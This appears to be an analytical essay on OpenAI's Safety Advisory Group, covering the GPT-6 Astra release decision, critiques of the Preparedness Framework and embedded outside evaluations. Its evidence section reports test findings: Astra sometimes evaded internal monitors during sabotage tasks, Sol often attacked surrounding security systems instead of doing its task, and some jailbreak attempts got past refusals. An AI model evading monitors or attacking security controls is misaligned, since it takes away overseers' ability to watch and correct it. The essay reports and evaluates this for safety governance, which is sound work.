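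OpenAI may well have followed the rule as written, and the delays were costly. But a reader of the 2025 version would probably have expected work on the model to stop, and OpenAI stopped only the parts it considered insufficiently secure.

### Who approved Astra

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The clearest public account of the decision is one sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that the internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's advice and Leadership's conclusion that the protections were good enough for a public release.

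So the group made a recommendation and Leadership approved the release, as the framework requires. OpenAI did not say whether Altman made the decision himself or delegated it. The group probably recommended the launch, but the sentence doesn't quite establish that, because OpenAI attributed to Leadership the finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The group might have attached conditions, or asked for something that Leadership turned down.

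OpenAI does not appear to have published the group's recommendation. The system card summarizes the Safeguards Report, omitting details that could help attackers, but that report is evidence given to the group rather than its advice.

It is also unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee cleared the release. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch. The committee may well have reviewed Astra, since it oversees major releases and Astra was the first model at Critical. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval. If the committee does nothing, Leadership's decision stands, so the release alone doesn't show that the directors agreed to it.

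The top level for cyberattacks in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI should also have written a justification for accepting Astra's risks, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. That document would help anyone trying to judge the decision, but OpenAI has promised to publish details of such assessments, not the full justification.

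### The evidence behind the decision

The finding that Astra was at Critical suggests that OpenAI was willing to reach an inconvenient conclusion. In the company's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. The browser attack took 29 hours, and Astra needed another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a rating below Critical, but it accepted a designation that brought delays and restrictions.

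It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI was relying on its other protections to catch those. In a separate test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did.

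OpenAI was less reassuring about its ability to monitor the model. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI's testers pushed it to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but OpenAI reported that the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

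OpenAI also restricted who could use the most powerful features, saying that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the restrictions on 1 September. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend such conditions, but it isn't known whether it recommended these.

A careful decision-maker could have approved the release on this evidence, particularly with limited access, or waited for the institute to finish its tests. Leadership had the authority to make that choice under the framework.

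On 28 September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes forgo a launch on safety grounds, but weaker evidence about the group, because it is unclear whether the group recommended against the release, or whether Leadership or the board's committee made the decision.

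## How outsiders judge the group's independence

OpenAI doesn't publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so outsiders have had to judge the group mainly by its written rules. The five questions below are useful for judging any company's internal safety committee. The answers for this group come from the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Question | Answer for the Safety Advisory Group |
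|---|---|
| Who appoints the members, and who can replace them? | OpenAI Leadership appoints them for a year at a time, and no rule protects them from removal. |
| Does the committee get its evidence directly? | Partly. Other staff supply the reports it reads, but it can ask for deeper testing and outside opinions. |
| Can it stop or delay a launch? | It can't stop one. It can ask for more evidence, but Leadership doesn't have to wait for it. |
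| Can it reach the board without going through management? | It has no written right to do so. The board's committee can demand information, but from Leadership. |
| Does the company publish its advice? | OpenAI doesn't promise to. Employees can ask for a summary, and the public gets a system card. |

The answers affect one another. If the group had a veto but the CEO still chose its members, a CEO set on a launch could replace anyone likely to use it. An advisory group could still have considerable influence if the directors or the public always learned when the CEO had overruled it, because the CEO would then have to defend the decision. The 2023 version came closer to this, since the chair sent the board the case for each decision. Losing that rule probably hurt the group's independence more than never having had a veto.

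### Critics of the written rules

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI received the 2023 version of the framework fairly warmly. They liked its example tests, its promise of safety drills and OpenAI's evident interest in feedback. They were less happy that the CEO held almost all the power. One early suggestion was to let the group's chair and the head of the Preparedness team each veto the release of any model they thought too likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI kept the group advisory when it rewrote the framework.

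A decent argument for leaving the decision to one person is that everyone knows who approved a model if it causes a disaster, whereas a CEO who needed two other signatures could share the blame. But this accountability works only if people can find out what advice the CEO received. With Astra, OpenAI didn't even say whether Altman had made the decision himself.

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in the April 2025 LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version had a clearer structure but weak commitments. Both judgements seem right, because the steps are easy to follow but end in the "sufficiently minimize" standard, which OpenAI interprets for itself.

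The most systematic criticism comes from an academic paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025). They used affordance analysis, which examines what an object lets people do and how strongly it pushes them to do it. They sorted the framework's clauses by strength for OpenAI Leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Weak clauses "allow" an action, stronger ones "encourage" or "request" it, and the strongest "demand" or "refuse" it, so that nobody can work around them.

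Coggins and colleagues found that the framework contains requests for testing but no requirements, and that the requests cover only parts of three of the 24 categories of AI risk in a list compiled at MIT. Their best point about the group is that leadership is responsible for appointing it and for providing the framework's resources, so a member who wanted more tests before a launch would depend on the CEO for both their seat and the budget. They recommend guaranteeing the group more resources, independence and time.

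Other parts of their argument are weaker. They reason that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any voluntary policy, including one that gave the group a veto, so it doesn't help distinguish good policies from bad ones. They also apply the point inconsistently, because they say the filibuster clause "refuses" the group any power to block Leadership, and in their scheme a refusal is as strong as a demand. Finally, they treat the CEO's power to appoint the group as control over who carries out risk evaluations, although other staff produce the test results and the group reviews them.

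They also object that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released after rating it "medium" for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. The 2023 rules allowed that release, so this objection is more about how much risk OpenAI accepts than about who decides.

Their most important factual mistake was to write that Altman "currently co-leads" the board's Safety and Security Committee. They cited the May 2024 announcement of its creation, but he had left the committee a year before their paper came out. The mistake affects their conclusion because OpenAI's design relies on the board for independence. Under that design, the CEO can appoint the group's members because directors outside management are meant to check what the CEO does with its advice.

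That is a reasonable division of labour, and the commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general have strengthened it. Coggins and colleagues point out that the board failed when it tried to hold Altman to account in 2023, but most of those directors then left, so the episode is limited evidence about the present board. A more serious problem is that the directors may never learn that the group and the CEO disagreed.

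Company-wide ratings are an imprecise way to judge one committee. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI about outside testing. OpenAI replied that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with independent labs, and had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as candidates for the final release. This is useful information about how OpenAI tests models, but a company could do all of this and still have a CEO who ignores the safety committee.

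### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council, writing that all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

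The three spend much of the letter responding to accusations. They deny leaking information to a news outlet about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Mikita Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies and kept his managers informed. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and reported it within minutes. She says she had already asked OpenAI to remove her access to that inbox. These are their own accounts, and they aren't enough to establish whether the dismissals were fair.

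The letter is weak evidence about the group. Its three writers don't describe how the group reviews models or accuse it of taking part in their dismissal. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let safety staff talk openly with outside experts under clear rules. None of these requests would change the group's powers.

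Their wider claim is that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, both inside the company and to outsiders. If this is right, it would affect the group too, because the group relies on other employees for most of its evidence and would have trouble noticing a warning that someone had decided not to write down. They have an obvious grievance, but they also praise the culture they worked in, where they say they could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals.

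Balesni says he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. This is mildly reassuring, because it means safety staff could sometimes reach directors without any written right to do so, and the group's chair may be able to as well. But informal access is easy to take away, and employees may now be more reluctant to use it.

### Outside assessors within OpenAI

Employees see things outsiders can't, which is a good argument for having an internal group. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this argument, though it reaches a different conclusion. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on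 a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

Employees can examine all of this, and they also know how the systems work. But OpenAI had many expert employees and a Safety Advisory Group when the breach happened. In the group's defence, its rules have it focus mostly on launches. Apollo concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees.

Outside testers had been working under tighter limits. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

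On 12 September, after details of the breach came out, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls and checking whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement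 looks "a lot like" contract work.

The Safety Advisory Group is not among the announced subjects. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, while the group's main job is to review severe risks before a launch. The assessors might find that the kind of evidence the group relies on is unsound, but they are less likely to learn whether the group gave good advice or whether Leadership followed it.

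Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, and it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI.

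Transluce can also take concerns directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. On paper, that gives a visiting research team a better route to the directors than the chair of OpenAI's own safety group has. It also shows that OpenAI can grant such a right by agreement, and it could give the group a similar right without giving it a veto.

Critics have focused on the gap between the pilot and Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI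 before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. That is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't excuse falling short of the original promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but judged that it fell short of what Altman had pledged.

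Even limited access can be useful, because an outside team may notice weaknesses that insiders missed. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors and had preliminarily agreed to another assessment of them.

Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about how much the November pilot will reveal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation.

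OpenAI's original description of the work mentioned selected public and unreleased models, along with training data and monitoring systems. If Meinke is right, the company has narrowed the work considerably. Apollo plans to publish two reports on the pilot and has the right to list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
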